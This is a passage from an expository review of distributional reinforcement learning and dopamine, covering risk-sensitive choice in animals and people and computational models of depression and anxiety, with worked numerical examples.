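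Kato and Morita also point out that REDRL needs optimistic errors to reach D1 neurons and pessimistic errors to reach D2 neurons, which would be difficult because dopamine fibres branch widely and the two types of neuron are intermingled in most of the striatum. Lowet and colleagues suggest that distinct groups of dopamine neurons form separate loops with each type, which anatomists could check. In a conference abstract, *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*, Matias (2025) instead attributes the distributional critic to dopamine neurons with broad projections.

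### From cues to actions

REDRL describes how the striatum learns about cues, but it is not straightforward to extend to choices. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that the known learning rule for D2 neurons would by itself reinforce activity that leads to bad outcomes. In its model, learning works only if the D1 neurons that promote the chosen action and the D2 neurons that oppose it become active together after the choice. A circuit could therefore represent both tails of a reward distribution well and still need another mechanism to learn how to act on them.

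The mice in Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues' experiment chose between variable rewards. An odour mixture indicated which of two ports would deliver water. A correct choice delivered a big or medium drop at one port and a medium or small drop at the other, with the two sizes equally likely at each port. When the odour was ambiguous, the mice favoured the port with the bigger drops, which got them 1.6 per cent more water than unbiased choices would have, close to the best possible gain of 2.2 per cent. Because that port had the higher mean reward, favouring it does not reveal the mice's attitude to risk.

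## Risky choice in animals and healthy people

The striatum of Lowet and colleagues' mice carried information about the spread of a reward, but the animals' licking showed no evidence that they used it. In experiments on risky choice, by contrast, animals and people clearly prefer some gambles to others with the same mean, but a learned distribution is only one of several possible causes.

A pessimistic readout makes some testable predictions. A chooser that applies CVaR or a low expectile at a fixed setting never prefers a gamble to a sure amount equal to the gamble's mean. Adding the same sure amount to every outcome does not change its preferences. Both predictions fail in some well-known experiments.

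### Gambling when hungry

A small bird in winter has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it has time for five more feeding visits, all to one of two patches. One patch always gives 2 seeds per visit, and the other gives 0 or 4 with equal chance. If the bird needs 8 more seeds, it is certain to survive at the constant patch, which provides 10, but has only an 81 per cent chance at the variable patch. If it needs 12, it can survive only by choosing the variable patch, where its chance is 50 per cent.

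Under the *energy budget rule*, which grew out of work by Caraco and colleagues in 1980, an animal choosing between a constant and a variable option with the same mean should take the constant one when it expects to meet its energy needs and the variable one when it does not. The means are not enough to follow the rule, because the animal has to know how likely each option is to meet its needs. The rule also shows that pessimism about the wrong quantity can be fatal. A bird that judged its total of seeds by CVaR, at any fixed α below 1, would always take the constant option, and would starve when that option fell short of its needs.

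Some early experiments agreed with the rule. *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions* (2010), a paper on hummingbirds, cites dark-eyed juncos as an example. These small songbirds preferred a constant reward when they were gaining more energy than they needed, had no preference when they were gaining just enough, and preferred a variable reward when they were gaining too little.

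Later evidence for the predicted switch is much weaker. In a 2013 critical review, Kacelnik and El Mouden concluded that most studies had failed to find it, even though journals had probably favoured positive results. The share of failures had also grown over time. They argued that even the early experiments gave no good reason to expect the switch, because the theory assumed that the animals knew all the probabilities. They recommended replacing this assumption with realistic models of learning and perception, including Weber's law, under which a given difference is harder to notice between larger amounts.

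Weber's law could produce risk aversion even in an animal whose choices take no account of survival. If an animal perceives amounts on a logarithmic scale and averages its perceptions, an even chance of 2 or 6 seeds seems like about 3.5, so it prefers a sure 4. If it perceives time the same way, an even chance of a 2- or 6-second delay seems like about 3.5 seconds, so it should prefer that to a fixed wait of 4. Neither preference depends on hunger, which might explain why, as of 1997, no experiment with variable delays had shown the switch that the budget rule predicts.

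*On the origin of risk sensitivity* defends a "gradual" version of the rule, which applies only when an animal's expected reserves are close to what it needs to survive the night. Further from that threshold, the choice has little effect on survival, so natural selection on it is weak. If the bird in the example needed only 2 more seeds, it would survive 97 per cent of the time even on the variable patch. The gradual rule fits the negative results better, but it is also harder to refute, because an experimenter who finds no switch may have tested animals whose reserves were too far above or below the threshold. A convincing test would have to measure each animal's reserves.

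Hunger may affect risky choice in people too, perhaps through learning. In *Gambling on an empty stomach*, van Swieten et al. (2023) report that hunger changed people's preferences for risks they had learned about from experience, but not for risks described to them. If hunger simply made each extra unit of reward worth more, it should have affected both.

### A utility curve in two monkeys

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured the risk attitudes of two macaques precisely enough to test the second prediction. The monkeys chose between a sure amount of juice and a gamble with an equal chance of either of two amounts. Bars on a screen showed the amounts, so the monkeys did not have to learn them by trial and error. The researchers varied the sure amount to find where each monkey was indifferent between it and the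 gamble.

When the gamble paid 0.1 or 0.4 ml, both monkeys sought risk and wanted more than the mean of 0.25 ml to give it up. When it paid 0.9 or 1.2 ml, both avoided risk and accepted less than the mean of 1.05 ml. The second gamble is the first with 0.8 ml added to each outcome. A chooser that valued gambles by a fixed expectile or CVaR would have had the same attitude to risk in both, so neither readout can explain these choices on its own.

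To measure the shape of monkeys' utility functions, Stauffer and colleagues first offered an even gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml of reward. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between this gamble and a sure 0.76 ml, which placed 0.76 ml halfway up the utility scale. The researchers then used 0.76 ml as an outcome in two new gambles to find the quarter points, and continued in this way. The resulting curve was steepest in the middle, bending upwards for small amounts and flattening for large ones. It predicted the monkeys' preferences for 12 gambles that the researchers had not used to construct it.

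The method assumes that monkeys weight the two outcomes of an even gamble equally. If they gave one outcome too much weight, the method would build that bias into the utility curve. Recordings from 83 dopamine neurons provide a partly independent check. In a task without choices, the monkeys received the larger outcome of three different gambles, each time 0.15 ml more than the gamble's mean. Although the prediction error in millilitres was the same in all three cases, the neurons responded about twice as strongly to the middle gamble, where the utility curve is steepest (an effect size of 1.4, against 0.7 for the small gamble and 0.6 for the large one). Responses to the smaller outcomes did not follow the curve reliably across the population, perhaps because dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that their firing can't fall much.

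These results suggest that the curvature enters before or during the calculation of the prediction error, which would mean the monkeys stored utilities instead of raw amounts. But they provide little evidence about how monkeys treat rare disasters, because the two animals tested had more than 10,000 trials of experience per gamble and their worst outcome was a small sip of juice.

The monkeys' choices are also hard to reconcile with the theory that positive prediction errors make a chooser seek risk. Moeller and colleagues found that people gambled more after positive errors than after negative ones, and that this difference emerged gradually as they learned. In Stauffer and colleagues' no-choice task, the cue for the large gamble raised the monkeys' dopamine firing and the cue for the small one lowered it. Yet when the monkeys had a choice, they avoided the large gamble and sought the small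 one. The errors may have differed in the choice sessions, but if they were the same, the monkeys' utility curves outweighed any effect of the errors on risk seeking.

### Stimulating D2 cells in rats

In the mouse experiments, researchers switched D2 neurons on and off in animals that were not choosing between options. *Nucleus accumbens D2R cells signal prior outcomes and control risky decision-making* (Zalocusky, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) describes the same manipulation in rats choosing between two options that gave the same amount of sugar on average. The safe option always gave a medium amount, and the risky one gave either a large or a small amount. Most rats preferred the safe option, but a minority repeatedly chose the risky one.

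Cells with D2 receptors in the nucleus accumbens were more active when a rat was deciding if a recent gamble had turned out badly, and this activity predicted a safe choice. The researchers then imitated the signal with brief pulses of light during the decision. According to The Scientist's *Neural basis of risk aversion*, they implanted optical fibres in 17 rats. Stimulation immediately reduced risky choices in the rats that favoured the gamble. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* notes that it had no such effect in rats that already avoided risk. Accounts differ on whether the risk-seeking rats became averse to the gamble or only lost their preference for it.

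Such an immediate change can't come from new learning rates, so the stimulation must have changed how the rats used what they already knew. That fits a pessimistic readout, but only if the light changed the weight of the pessimistic channels. In the earlier two-channel example for mice, the D1 and D2 channels hold 6.4 and 1.6 for an even chance of 0 or 8, and both hold 4 for a sure 4. If stimulation lowered the D2 value of each option by the same amount, the gamble and the sure option would still have equal averages. If it tripled the weight of the D2 channel, the gamble's weighted average would fall to 2.8, while the sure option's would stay at 4.

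A simpler explanation needs no stored distribution. The natural signal followed recent disappointments, so stimulating the cells may have acted like a false memory of a loss. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* proposes an intermediate explanation, in which D1 cells weigh the benefits of an action and D2 cells its costs. A run of poor rewards lowers dopamine, which shifts the balance towards costs at the next choice. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by varying the spread of the gamble while keeping recent outcomes the same. A change in weighting should have a greater effect on wider gambles.

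Nachev et al., in *Dynamic risk control by human nucleus accumbens*, found that electrical stimulation of the same region made psychiatric patients' choices riskier, the opposite of the effect in rats. This does not contradict the rat result, because an electrode affects every type of cell around it.

### How avoidance imitates risk aversion

In all of these explanations, the animal has some attitude to risk, built into its utilities, its learning or its readout. But a learner can avoid a gamble without any such attitude, as in the earlier example of the two levers. This possibility is the main rival to any distributional account of choices learned from experience. Denrell and March analysed it in 2001 as the "hot stove effect", and Niv and colleagues described it in a 2002 study of foraging bees.

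Consider a learner that remembers only the last outcome of each option. It can take a sure 20 or an even chance of 0 or 40, and it picks whichever looks better 90 per cent of the time. The effect develops as follows:

1. After a win, the gamble looks better than the sure 20. The learner usually plays it again, and half the time it then gets nothing. A good memory lasts about 2 trials on average.
2. After a loss, the gamble looks worse. The learner now plays it on only one trial in ten, and only half of those plays pay 40. A bad memory lasts about 20 trials.
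3. The learner therefore has a bad memory of the gamble 90 per cent of the time, and chooses it on only 18 per cent of trials.

Wins and losses change the stored value by the same rule, and the readout is neutral. The bias comes entirely from the learner's choices. A learner tends to avoid an option it underestimates, so it misses the outcomes that would correct the error, but it keeps choosing an option it overestimates and sees the outcomes that correct it. The effect is weaker in learners with longer memories, because one bad outcome changes their estimates less.

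This avoidance is timid in the sense defined at the start. If the gamble gave 0 or 60, it would average 30, but the learner would still choose it only 18 per cent of the time and would earn 21.8 per trial instead of the 30 it would get by always gambling. If the bad outcome were an injury, the learner would have fewer injuries only because it gambled less often, like the reluctant delivery robot.

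Experimenters can interrupt the process by showing what the unchosen option would have paid. In the example, good and bad memories of the gamble would then be equally common, and the learner would choose it half the time. Any remaining aversion would need another explanation, but seeing missed winnings may also cause regret, which can itself affect choice. Forced trials, in which only one option is available, give the learner some of the same information. The design described earlier, in which people learn first and then choose without feedback, also works if everyone sees the same outcomes while learning. Describing the outcomes, as Stauffer and colleagues did with bars, removes most of the need to learn. Their monkeys' choices also did not depend on the previous outcome, so avoidance after bad luck can't explain their preferences.

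### Asymmetric learning in people

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, scanned the brains of 16 people while they played coloured slot machines whose payoffs they had to discover. One machine always paid 20 cents, and another paid 0 or 40 cents with equal chance. Of the 234 trials, 30 were choices between these two, and each of the two also appeared alone in 24 forced trials. Most people preferred the sure 20 cents and a few preferred the gamble, but some people's preferences shifted a good deal between sessions.

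The model with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors outperformed the model with curved utility in 15 of the 16 people. Adding the second learning rate to an ordinary learning model significantly improved the fit in 14 people, while adding curved utility did so in only 6. The asymmetry between the fitted learning rates correlated with risk aversion (r = 0.90), but this is not independent evidence because the researchers estimated both from largely the same choices. Avoidance after bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the forced trials limited it and it can't produce risk seeking.

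The scans provide a more independent test. Activity in the nucleus accumbens behaved like a prediction error, so Niv and colleagues used its response when a machine appeared to estimate that machine's learned value. They took these estimates from forced trials, where the person's preferences could not affect which machine they saw. People whose accumbens responded more to the sure machine than to the gamble chose the sure machine more often (r = 0.60). With 16 people, the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.15 and 0.85.

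If the accumbens response reflects stored value, this finding favours biased learning over a biased readout, because a biased readout would leave the gamble's stored value centred on 20 cents. But a scanner pools the activity of many neurons, and the response to a cue may already reflect the readout's output. The scans also showed no asymmetry between responses to wins and losses that matched people's risk attitudes. Niv and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry could arise in the synapses that dopamine acts on.

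They also raise the possibility that the brain learns an option's mean and its risk separately and combines them later. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (Kim, Hellrung and colleagues, 2025), a brain-imaging study in which participants made no choices, found signals in the insula that tracked errors in predicting risk itself. A chooser that learns only the mean and spread of outcomes could show many of the same preferences as one that learns the full distribution.

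Shen and colleagues tested their curved version of asymmetric learning on a longer task. Thirty people played an investor who could put 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros into a share. Each round had three decisions, and the size of each investment determined which market conditions came next. High investments led along the most profitable path, with an average total of 90 per round, while low investments led to an average loss of 9.75 with less variation. Seventeen people mostly took the profitable path, six mostly took the losing one, and seven had no clear preference.

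A curved response to prediction errors explained these choices far better than ordinary learning, improving a score that penalises extra parameters by about 500 points. Curving the rewards instead improved the score by only 23. Most people were risk-averse for positive errors and risk-seeking for negative ones, which resembles the pattern in prospect theory, a standard account of human choice under risk. The model's prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, the region that includes the accumbens. Its values also correlated with activity in the striatum, insula and cingulate cortex, while the values from ordinary learning did not correlate with activity in any of these regions.

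After each decision, the screen showed the change in share price and the most the person could have earned, so a cautious investor could see what a larger stake would have paid. This feedback works against avoidance after bad luck, but only partly, because someone who kept investing little rarely reached the profitable market conditions and had little chance to learn about them. The six people on the losing path may have disliked risk, or they may never have discovered those conditions. In either case, their caution led to steadier results but an average loss.

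### Uncertainty aversion in the two-step task

Gagne and Dayan fitted a distributional readout directly to human choices, using existing data from the two-step task, a standard test of planning. In each of 200 trials, a person first chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to one of two further pairs of options with probability 0.7 and to the other pair with probability 0.3. The person then picks an option from that pair and either wins a reward or gets nothing. The chances of winning drift over time. From an online sample of more than 2,000 people, Gagne and Dayan included the 792 who had responded on every trial.

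Their model kept a mean and a variance for each option. The variance shrank when the person tried the option and grew when they did not. The model chose between options by the CVaR of each option's distribution. Each person had their own α, which was the same at both steps, as in the fixed form of CVaR. The baseline model was the same except that α was always 1, so only the mean affected choice.

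The CVaR model had a slightly better average score, 368.8 against 371.5 (lower is better, and the score penalises extra parameters), but it was the preferred model for only 40.2 per cent of people. For many of them the improvement was substantial, often with α below 0.2. A version based on the best outcomes instead of the worst did less well. When Gagne and Dayan simulated choices with known values of α and re-estimated them from those choices, the true and estimated values had a rank correlation of 0.71, so individual estimates are informative but rough.

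In the reanalysis, the CVaR model also gave the risk-averse group higher learning rates than the baseline model did, and less *perseveration*, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its value. A simulation shows how risk aversion can be mistaken for slow learning or perseveration. A chooser has taken option A for several trials when A stops winning. Option B, which it has not tried recently, has an estimated even chance of winning. The chooser switches to B on trial 10 at α = 1, but on trials 11, 12 and 13 at α = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because B's value is more uncertain. A model that ignores uncertainty can fit this delay only with a lower learning rate or more perseveration. Even with the CVaR model, some perseveration remained in the real data.

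The variance in this model measures how unsure a person is about the chance of winning, so the model's caution differs from aversion to a gamble with known odds. Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that their CVaR mixes this uncertainty with outcome risk. The task provides almost no information about attitudes to outcome risk, because the prize is always the same. If the odds were known, a 60 per cent chance of the prize would be at least as good as a 40 per cent chance at every level of α. The measured caution must therefore be mostly a dislike of model uncertainty.

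This dislike can sustain itself. The model's estimate for an option that a person never tries drifts to a mean of 0.5 with a variance of 0.1. At α = 0.1, the option's CVaR is about 0, as if it never gave a reward. A familiar option with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would have a CVaR of about 0.12, so the chooser would stay with it and collect no evidence about the better one. This caution would not make the chooser any safer, because the worst outcome of either option is winning nothing. Free information about the untried option would distinguish this chooser from one that acts out of habit, because only the habitual chooser should then stay with the familiar option.

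### Newer distributional models

Recent distributional models of choice have mostly been simulations. In *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026) give each agent a small population of simulated neurons, each tuned to a particular reward size. The agent learns a distribution over these sizes, distorts it towards the better outcomes and chooses by the mean of the distorted distribution. The model reproduces known patterns in risky choice, simpler bandit tasks and social coordination, but this is a weaker test than predicting individual choices better than a rival model.

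Their simulations add another explanation for perseveration. An agent with only a few neurons to represent returns can get stuck on one option, in extreme cases permanently. Bad luck with the other options can't be the cause, because the model averages out chance and updates every action at each step, including those the agent doesn't take. If brains represent returns this coarsely, a person who keeps repeating a poor choice may be neither averse to uncertainty nor slow to learn.

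The Balloon Analogue Risk Task could provide a better test of CVaR over several steps. A person earns money with each pump of a simulated balloon, but loses it if the balloon bursts. Mahajan and Seymour describe work by Sui and colleagues that models a player who is uncertain about the balloon and learns about it with each pump. In early results, precommitted CVaR was more cautious within a single trial than nested CVaR at the same nominal α. This matches the earlier survival example, with a burst in place of a death. Experimenters could fit both forms to people's pumping to see which one people use, if they also measured when each person expected the balloon to burst.

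## Computational models of anxiety and depression

Depression involves persistent low mood or a loss of pleasure. Anxiety involves an exaggerated sense of threat and avoidance that often begins long before any danger is near. Computational psychiatry tries to explain such symptoms by changes in how the brain learns or chooses. In two proposed models of depression, a person learns too little from good surprises or loses the channels that hold optimistic predictions. In two proposed models of anxiety, a person learns the outcome distribution accurately but judges it by its worst outcomes, or expects to make bad choices later on. In simple tasks, all four models produce similar cautious behaviour, so telling them apart requires carefully chosen experiments.

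### Learning less from good surprises

Daniel Bennett and Yael Niv proposed in 2020 that people with depression have a lower learning rate for positive prediction errors (α⁺) than for negative ones (α⁻). Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, explaining that α⁺ may fall while α⁻ rises or stays the same.

Lowering α⁺ or raising α⁻ can lead to the same final value, but at different speeds. Suppose both rates are normally 0.1. Halving α⁺ or doubling α⁻ gives τ = 1/3, so the learned value of an even gamble between 0 and 1 settles at about 0.33 in either case. For an option that always gives a reward of 1, however, a learner with the halved α⁺ reaches only 0.40 after ten rewards, while one with the doubled α⁻ reaches 0.65, the same as a healthy learner. Botvinick and colleagues interpret the patient studies as showing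 that learning from good outcomes tends to be weaker in depression, while learning from bad outcomes is less affected and sometimes stronger. That pattern fits a lower α⁺ better than a higher α⁻ alone.

Both learners eventually value the sure option correctly because its payoff never varies, so the model produces pessimism only where outcomes are unpredictable. Botvinick and colleagues link low values to low mood using work by Rutledge and colleagues, who found that people's moment-to-moment mood partly followed the value they expected. On this account, depressed people can enjoy a reward as much as anyone when they receive it, and there is little evidence that they enjoy immediate rewards less.

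A competing explanation is that every reward is worth less to people with depression. If each reward were worth 60 per cent of its normal value, an even gamble between 0 and 1 and a sure 0.5 would both be worth 0.3, and the person would be indifferent between them. A learner with unequal learning rates (τ = 0.3) also values the gamble at 0.3, but it values the sure option at 0.5 and so chooses it. Evidence that depressed people undervalue sure and risky rewards in the same proportion would therefore count against unequal learning rates. If depressed people avoided gambles when they were only told the odds, that aversion would need another cause, because they would have had nothing to learn.

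### Silencing the optimistic dopamine neurons

Bennett and Niv's rule describes a bias but doesn't identify what goes wrong in the brain. Without running new experiments, Botvinick and colleagues suggest a cause by combining the rule with research on stressed rodents and evidence for optimistic and pessimistic channels among dopamine neurons.

Most of the rodent research comes from Grace and colleagues, who studied the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain region where the dopamine recordings described earlier were made. In healthy animals, the ventral pallidum inhibits a sizable share of the dopamine neurons there, keeping them silent. Prolonged mild stress silences many more, but those that stay active fire much as before. Grace and colleagues traced this effect to changes in the amygdala and part of the prefrontal cortex. Other experiments suggest that the silencing affects behaviour. Stimulating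 the area with light can prevent stressed animals from developing depression-like behaviour, and silencing or destroying its dopamine neurons can produce it.

Some other animal models of depression have given contrasting results, and the evidence from humans is weaker still. Parkinson's disease can destroy dopamine neurons in this area, and about 35 per cent of patients also have depression. Among older people, those with a lower density of dopamine neurons there had worse depressive symptoms. But these losses are permanent, whereas Grace and colleagues regard the silencing of dopamine neurons in depression as reversible.

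A general loss of dopamine neurons would weaken both bursts and dips, so learning from losses should suffer as much as learning from gains. This doesn't match the patient studies. Botvinick and colleagues therefore propose that stress mainly silences the optimistic neurons. Most of the neurons still active would then respond more strongly to negative errors than to positive ones, and the whole population would behave like Bennett and Niv's biased learner.

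One simulated learner had a full range of expectile channels, and a second, "depressed" learner lacked the upper channels. In a gamble that won or lost a dollar with even odds, the depressed learner settled on a lower value for the gamble and produced smaller prediction errors in total, especially after wins. It learned faster to avoid losing a dollar than to gain one. Given a choice between a sure 50 cents and an even chance of a dollar or nothing, it came to prefer the sure 50 cents.

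Five channels are enough to show how these results arise. The channels in the table have τ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each has a learning rate of 0.2τ for positive errors and 0.2(1 − τ) for negative ones, and its response is the error multiplied by τ if positive or by 1 − τ if negative. All values start at zero, and amounts are in dollars.

| Task and measure | All five channels | Top two silent |
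|---|---|---|
| Win or lose 1: average learned value | 0 | −0.40 |
| Win or lose 1: total response to a first win | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Win or lose 1: total response to a first loss | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| Gain 1 or nothing: difference in value after five tries of each | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Lose 1 or nothing: difference in value after five tries of each | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Sure 0.5 against an even chance of 0 or 1: final values | 0.5 against 0.5 | 0.5 against 0.3 |

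In this small version, the weaker response to wins is temporary. Once the values settle, each channel's upward and downward updates balance, so silencing the top two channels reduces the responses to wins and losses equally, by about a third. Experimenters should probably look for the difference early in learning.

Botvinick and colleagues describe the selective silencing as the most speculative part of the theory. The results in the table depend on it, because silencing two channels at random would leave the learned values unbiased on average. To show that selectivity is plausible, they mention the biological differences between D1 and D2 neurons in the striatum, the uneven damage that Parkinson's disease does to dopamine neurons, and the gradient of optimism that Muller and colleagues found in monkeys. None of this shows that stress can selectively silence optimistic dopamine neurons, and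 the D1 and D2 evidence concerns only the neurons that receive dopamine.

The main test would be to repeat the mouse recordings of dopamine neurons in rodents after prolonged mild stress. If the theory is right, optimistic neurons, which respond more steeply to positive prediction errors than to negative ones, should be scarce among those still active. If the mix is the same as in unstressed animals, stress silences neurons indiscriminately and the central claim is wrong. A shortage of optimistic neurons would not prove that stress had silenced them, because it might instead have changed how individual neurons respond, which Botvinick and colleagues acknowledge would have similar consequences. Recording the same neurons from before the stress to after it would distinguish these two explanations.

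They also predict that long-term inhibition of D1 neurons, but not D2 neurons, will lead to depression-like symptoms. Lowet and colleagues inhibited each type for only two seconds at a time, which is far too short to test this.

The theory doesn't address disturbed sleep, and it doesn't directly explain why depressed people make gloomy predictions about specific future events. The behavioural evidence for it is also weaker than the simulations might suggest, because the risk aversion and uneven learning have not appeared under every experimental condition.

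### Low α, avoidance and worry

*Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022) applies CVaR to anxiety. On this account, an anxious person may know the probabilities accurately but judge each prospect by the worst small fraction of its outcomes, and avoidance is the best policy given that preference. An earlier version of the idea, in *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning* (Gagne and Dayan, 2020), attributed both avoidance and worry to exaggerated risk preferences.

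Suppose a party has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 4, a 15 per cent chance of being worth nothing and a 5 per cent chance of a humiliation worth −20. Its mean is 2.2, so a risk-neutral person goes. A person with α = 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, half of which are humiliations and half worth nothing, and so values the party at −10. Anyone with α below 0.45 would stay at home. Unlike many fears, this one corresponds to a real danger, and staying at home does prevent it, but it also means missing a party that would usually have been good.

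The explanation of worry concerns *offline planning*, the thinking an agent does while it isn't acting. Mahajan and Seymour describe the model as prioritised replay with a CVaR objective. In prioritised replay, an idle agent replays the experiences that would most improve its later choices. When α is low, most of these experiences bear on the worst outcomes.

The party example shows why. Suppose an hour of thought could produce either a way to leave early, which would limit the humiliation to −5, or a way to enjoy a good evening more, which would raise its worth from 4 to 6. A risk-neutral person would spend the hour on the second plan, because it adds more to the mean (1.6 against 0.75). At α = 0.1, the second plan adds nothing, while planning for the humiliation raises the party's worth from −10 to −2.5. The anxious person therefore spends the hour thinking about being humiliated. This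 doesn't change their decision, because −2.5 is still worse than the 0 they get by staying at home.

If worry works like this, people who worry more should have a lower α when they choose, and they should dwell more on bad outcomes that a plan could improve than on those no plan could affect. According to *Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025), clinicians have suggested but not shown how anxiety involves altered planning, and more work is needed on how anxious people represent a task and control their own planning.

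The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the balloon-pumping game described earlier, is one way to measure α over several steps. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, by Sui, Dayan and Lloyd, calculates the best CVaR policies for the task and simulates players who update their beliefs about the balloon's capacity after each trial. The simulated players generally approached the best policy for their α, but the more risk-averse ones did so more slowly, probably because a player who stops early sees few bursts and so learns little about how much the balloon can hold.

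A small example shows why the precommitted form of CVaR is more cautious than the nested one in this task, a result that surprised Sui and colleagues. Suppose a balloon is equally likely to burst on any of ten pumps, each pump earns 1, and α = 0.4 for the two cautious players:

| Player | Stops after | Chance of a burst | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 5 pumps | 50% | 2.5 |
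| Nested CVaR | 3 pumps | 30% | 2.1 |
| Precommitted CVaR | 2 pumps | 20% | 1.6 |

After two safe pumps, the chance that the third bursts the balloon is 1 in 8. The nested player still uses α = 0.4, so a burst makes up less than a third of the worst 40% of outcomes, and pumping is worth 2.06, slightly more than the 2 in hand. The precommitted player's α has fallen to 0.25, because the player has survived two of the bad outcomes it allowed for. A burst now makes up half of the worst 25% of outcomes, and pumping is worth only 1.5. The precommitted α can only fall during a trial, because the trial continues only if the balloon hasn't burst. Both cautious players burst fewer balloons, but a burst loses only the winnings, so their caution just lowers their average earnings.

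Sui and colleagues had yet to test these predictions on people. They also planned to model a player with a limited number of balloons, who might risk an early one to learn more about the rest.

### Doubting one's own future choices

A danger that a person can reliably avoid later is hardly a threat now. For example, a pedestrian who obeys traffic signals gains almost nothing by staying indoors to avoid cars. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) propose in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* that anxious people don't count on being able to avoid danger later, because they expect to choose badly then.

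Zorowitz and colleagues replace Q-learning's assumption of perfect later choices with a mixture of the best and worst later actions:

$$Q_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[w \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') + (1-w)\min_{a'} Q_w(s',a')\Big]$$

Here Q_w(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and *w* is the person's confidence in their later choices. At w = 1, this is the ordinary rule. At w = 0, the person expects to take the worst possible action at every later step. This belief is false, because the person actually picks the highest-valued action at each step.

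Suppose someone at home is deciding whether to go to a café that is worth 3. On the way they must cross a road, where waiting for the signal is safe and stepping straight out is worth −10. If they give the safe choice a weight of w = 0.7, the trip is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9, so they stay in. If a friend drove them to the kerb, they would wait for the signal and reach the café safely. At w = 0.8, the trip is worth 0.4 and they go, but a trip across two such roads would be worth −1.68. Each later choice is another chance to imagine a mistake, so fear spreads to places further from the danger.

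Zorowitz and colleagues first showed this in an open grid with one rewarding square, worth 10, and one harmful one, worth −10. At w = 1, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, even those right beside it. At w = 0.5, negative values spread outwards from the harmful square, and at w = 0 they spread further and the agent took a longer detour. Every move worked as intended, so the detour prevented no harm and the agent was timid in the sense used earlier.

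SARSA, the algorithm that learned a path away from the cliff edge, also allows for later mistakes, but these are mistakes it actually makes. Someone who did step into the road on 30 per cent of trips would be right to stay at home. A therapist would therefore need to know both how often the feared mistake happens and how often the person expects it.

The model also reproduces several laboratory findings. In a simulated balloon task with up to 20 pumps, agents with w = 0.6 and w = 0.2 cashed out earlier than one with w = 1, as anxious people tend to do. In an experiment with virtual predators, more anxious people fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. The model fits this specific pattern because a person facing a fast predator has no later choice to worry about. However, Zorowitz and colleagues knew of this result when they published the model, so it does not confirm a new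 prediction.

A third simulation concerns people who avoid a large early loss even when a larger gain follows. One explanation is that they stop thinking about a plan once it reaches a large loss, which is called *aversive pruning*. In the model, they instead consider the later gain but expect to miss it by choosing badly. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by varying the size of the gain. As it grows, people who doubt their later choices should gradually become more willing to accept the early loss, while people who prune should not respond.

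Zorowitz and colleagues also predict that anxious people have a weaker preference for options that lead to a further choice. Most people prefer such options even when the choice brings no advantage, but in the simulations, agents with a low *w* preferred them less strongly. If anxious people valued further choice as much as others do, that would be evidence against the model, at least in the form that concerns one's own actions.

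A person might trust their own choices but expect the environment to produce bad outcomes, or might assume the worst about the situation they are already in. Zorowitz and colleagues expect these beliefs to cause much the same avoidance but to need different therapy. They consider their model better suited to generalised and social anxiety than to obsessive-compulsive disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, and they don't apply it to single-step tasks.

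Anxiety often comes before depression, and the model offers one possible explanation. In a simulation with w = 0.6, negative value spread step by step as the agent learned, until it expected no reward and stopped acting. This agent becomes pessimistic because it avoids rewards, unlike Bennett and Niv's learner, which does so because it learns too little from the rewards it receives.

### Where their predictions differ

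The table summarises what each model implies when nothing else about the person changes.

| | Unequal learning rates | Optimistic channels silent | Low α | Doubts about later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where pessimism enters | Learning | The surviving channels | The readout | Beliefs about future actions |
| One-step gamble learned from experience | Averse | Averse | Averse | Neutral |
| One-step gamble with described odds | Neutral | Depends on whether the channels represent described odds | Averse | Neutral |
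| If the readout alone returns to normal | Avoidance persists | Avoidance persists | Avoidance can end at once | Avoidance persists |

The two models of depression are hard to tell apart from behaviour. A single value learned at τ = 0.3 matches the average of the three surviving channels for the even gamble and stays close to it for most others. This is expected, because Botvinick and colleagues propose the silencing as a cause of the bias that Bennett and Niv describe. Even if recordings from stressed rodents ruled out the silencing, the learning rule could still be right, because the bias could have another cause.

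The two models of anxiety are easier to tell apart. On the ten-pump balloon, a player with w = 0.2 stops after three pumps, as does the nested player with α = 0.4. If each player knows the odds and has to fix the number of pumps before starting, the player with w = 0.2 goes up to five, the risk-neutral number, because it has no later choices to doubt. The nested player drops to two because it now faces one gamble instead of a series. The precommitted player stays at two.

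The difference also matters for treatment. Mahajan and Seymour ask whether a patient who avoids too much has a pathological objective or applies a poor heuristic to a normal one. A patient with a very low α has an unusual objective, and correcting their beliefs about the odds won't help if those beliefs are already accurate. If *w* is low instead, the patient's objective is normal but they mispredict their own actions.

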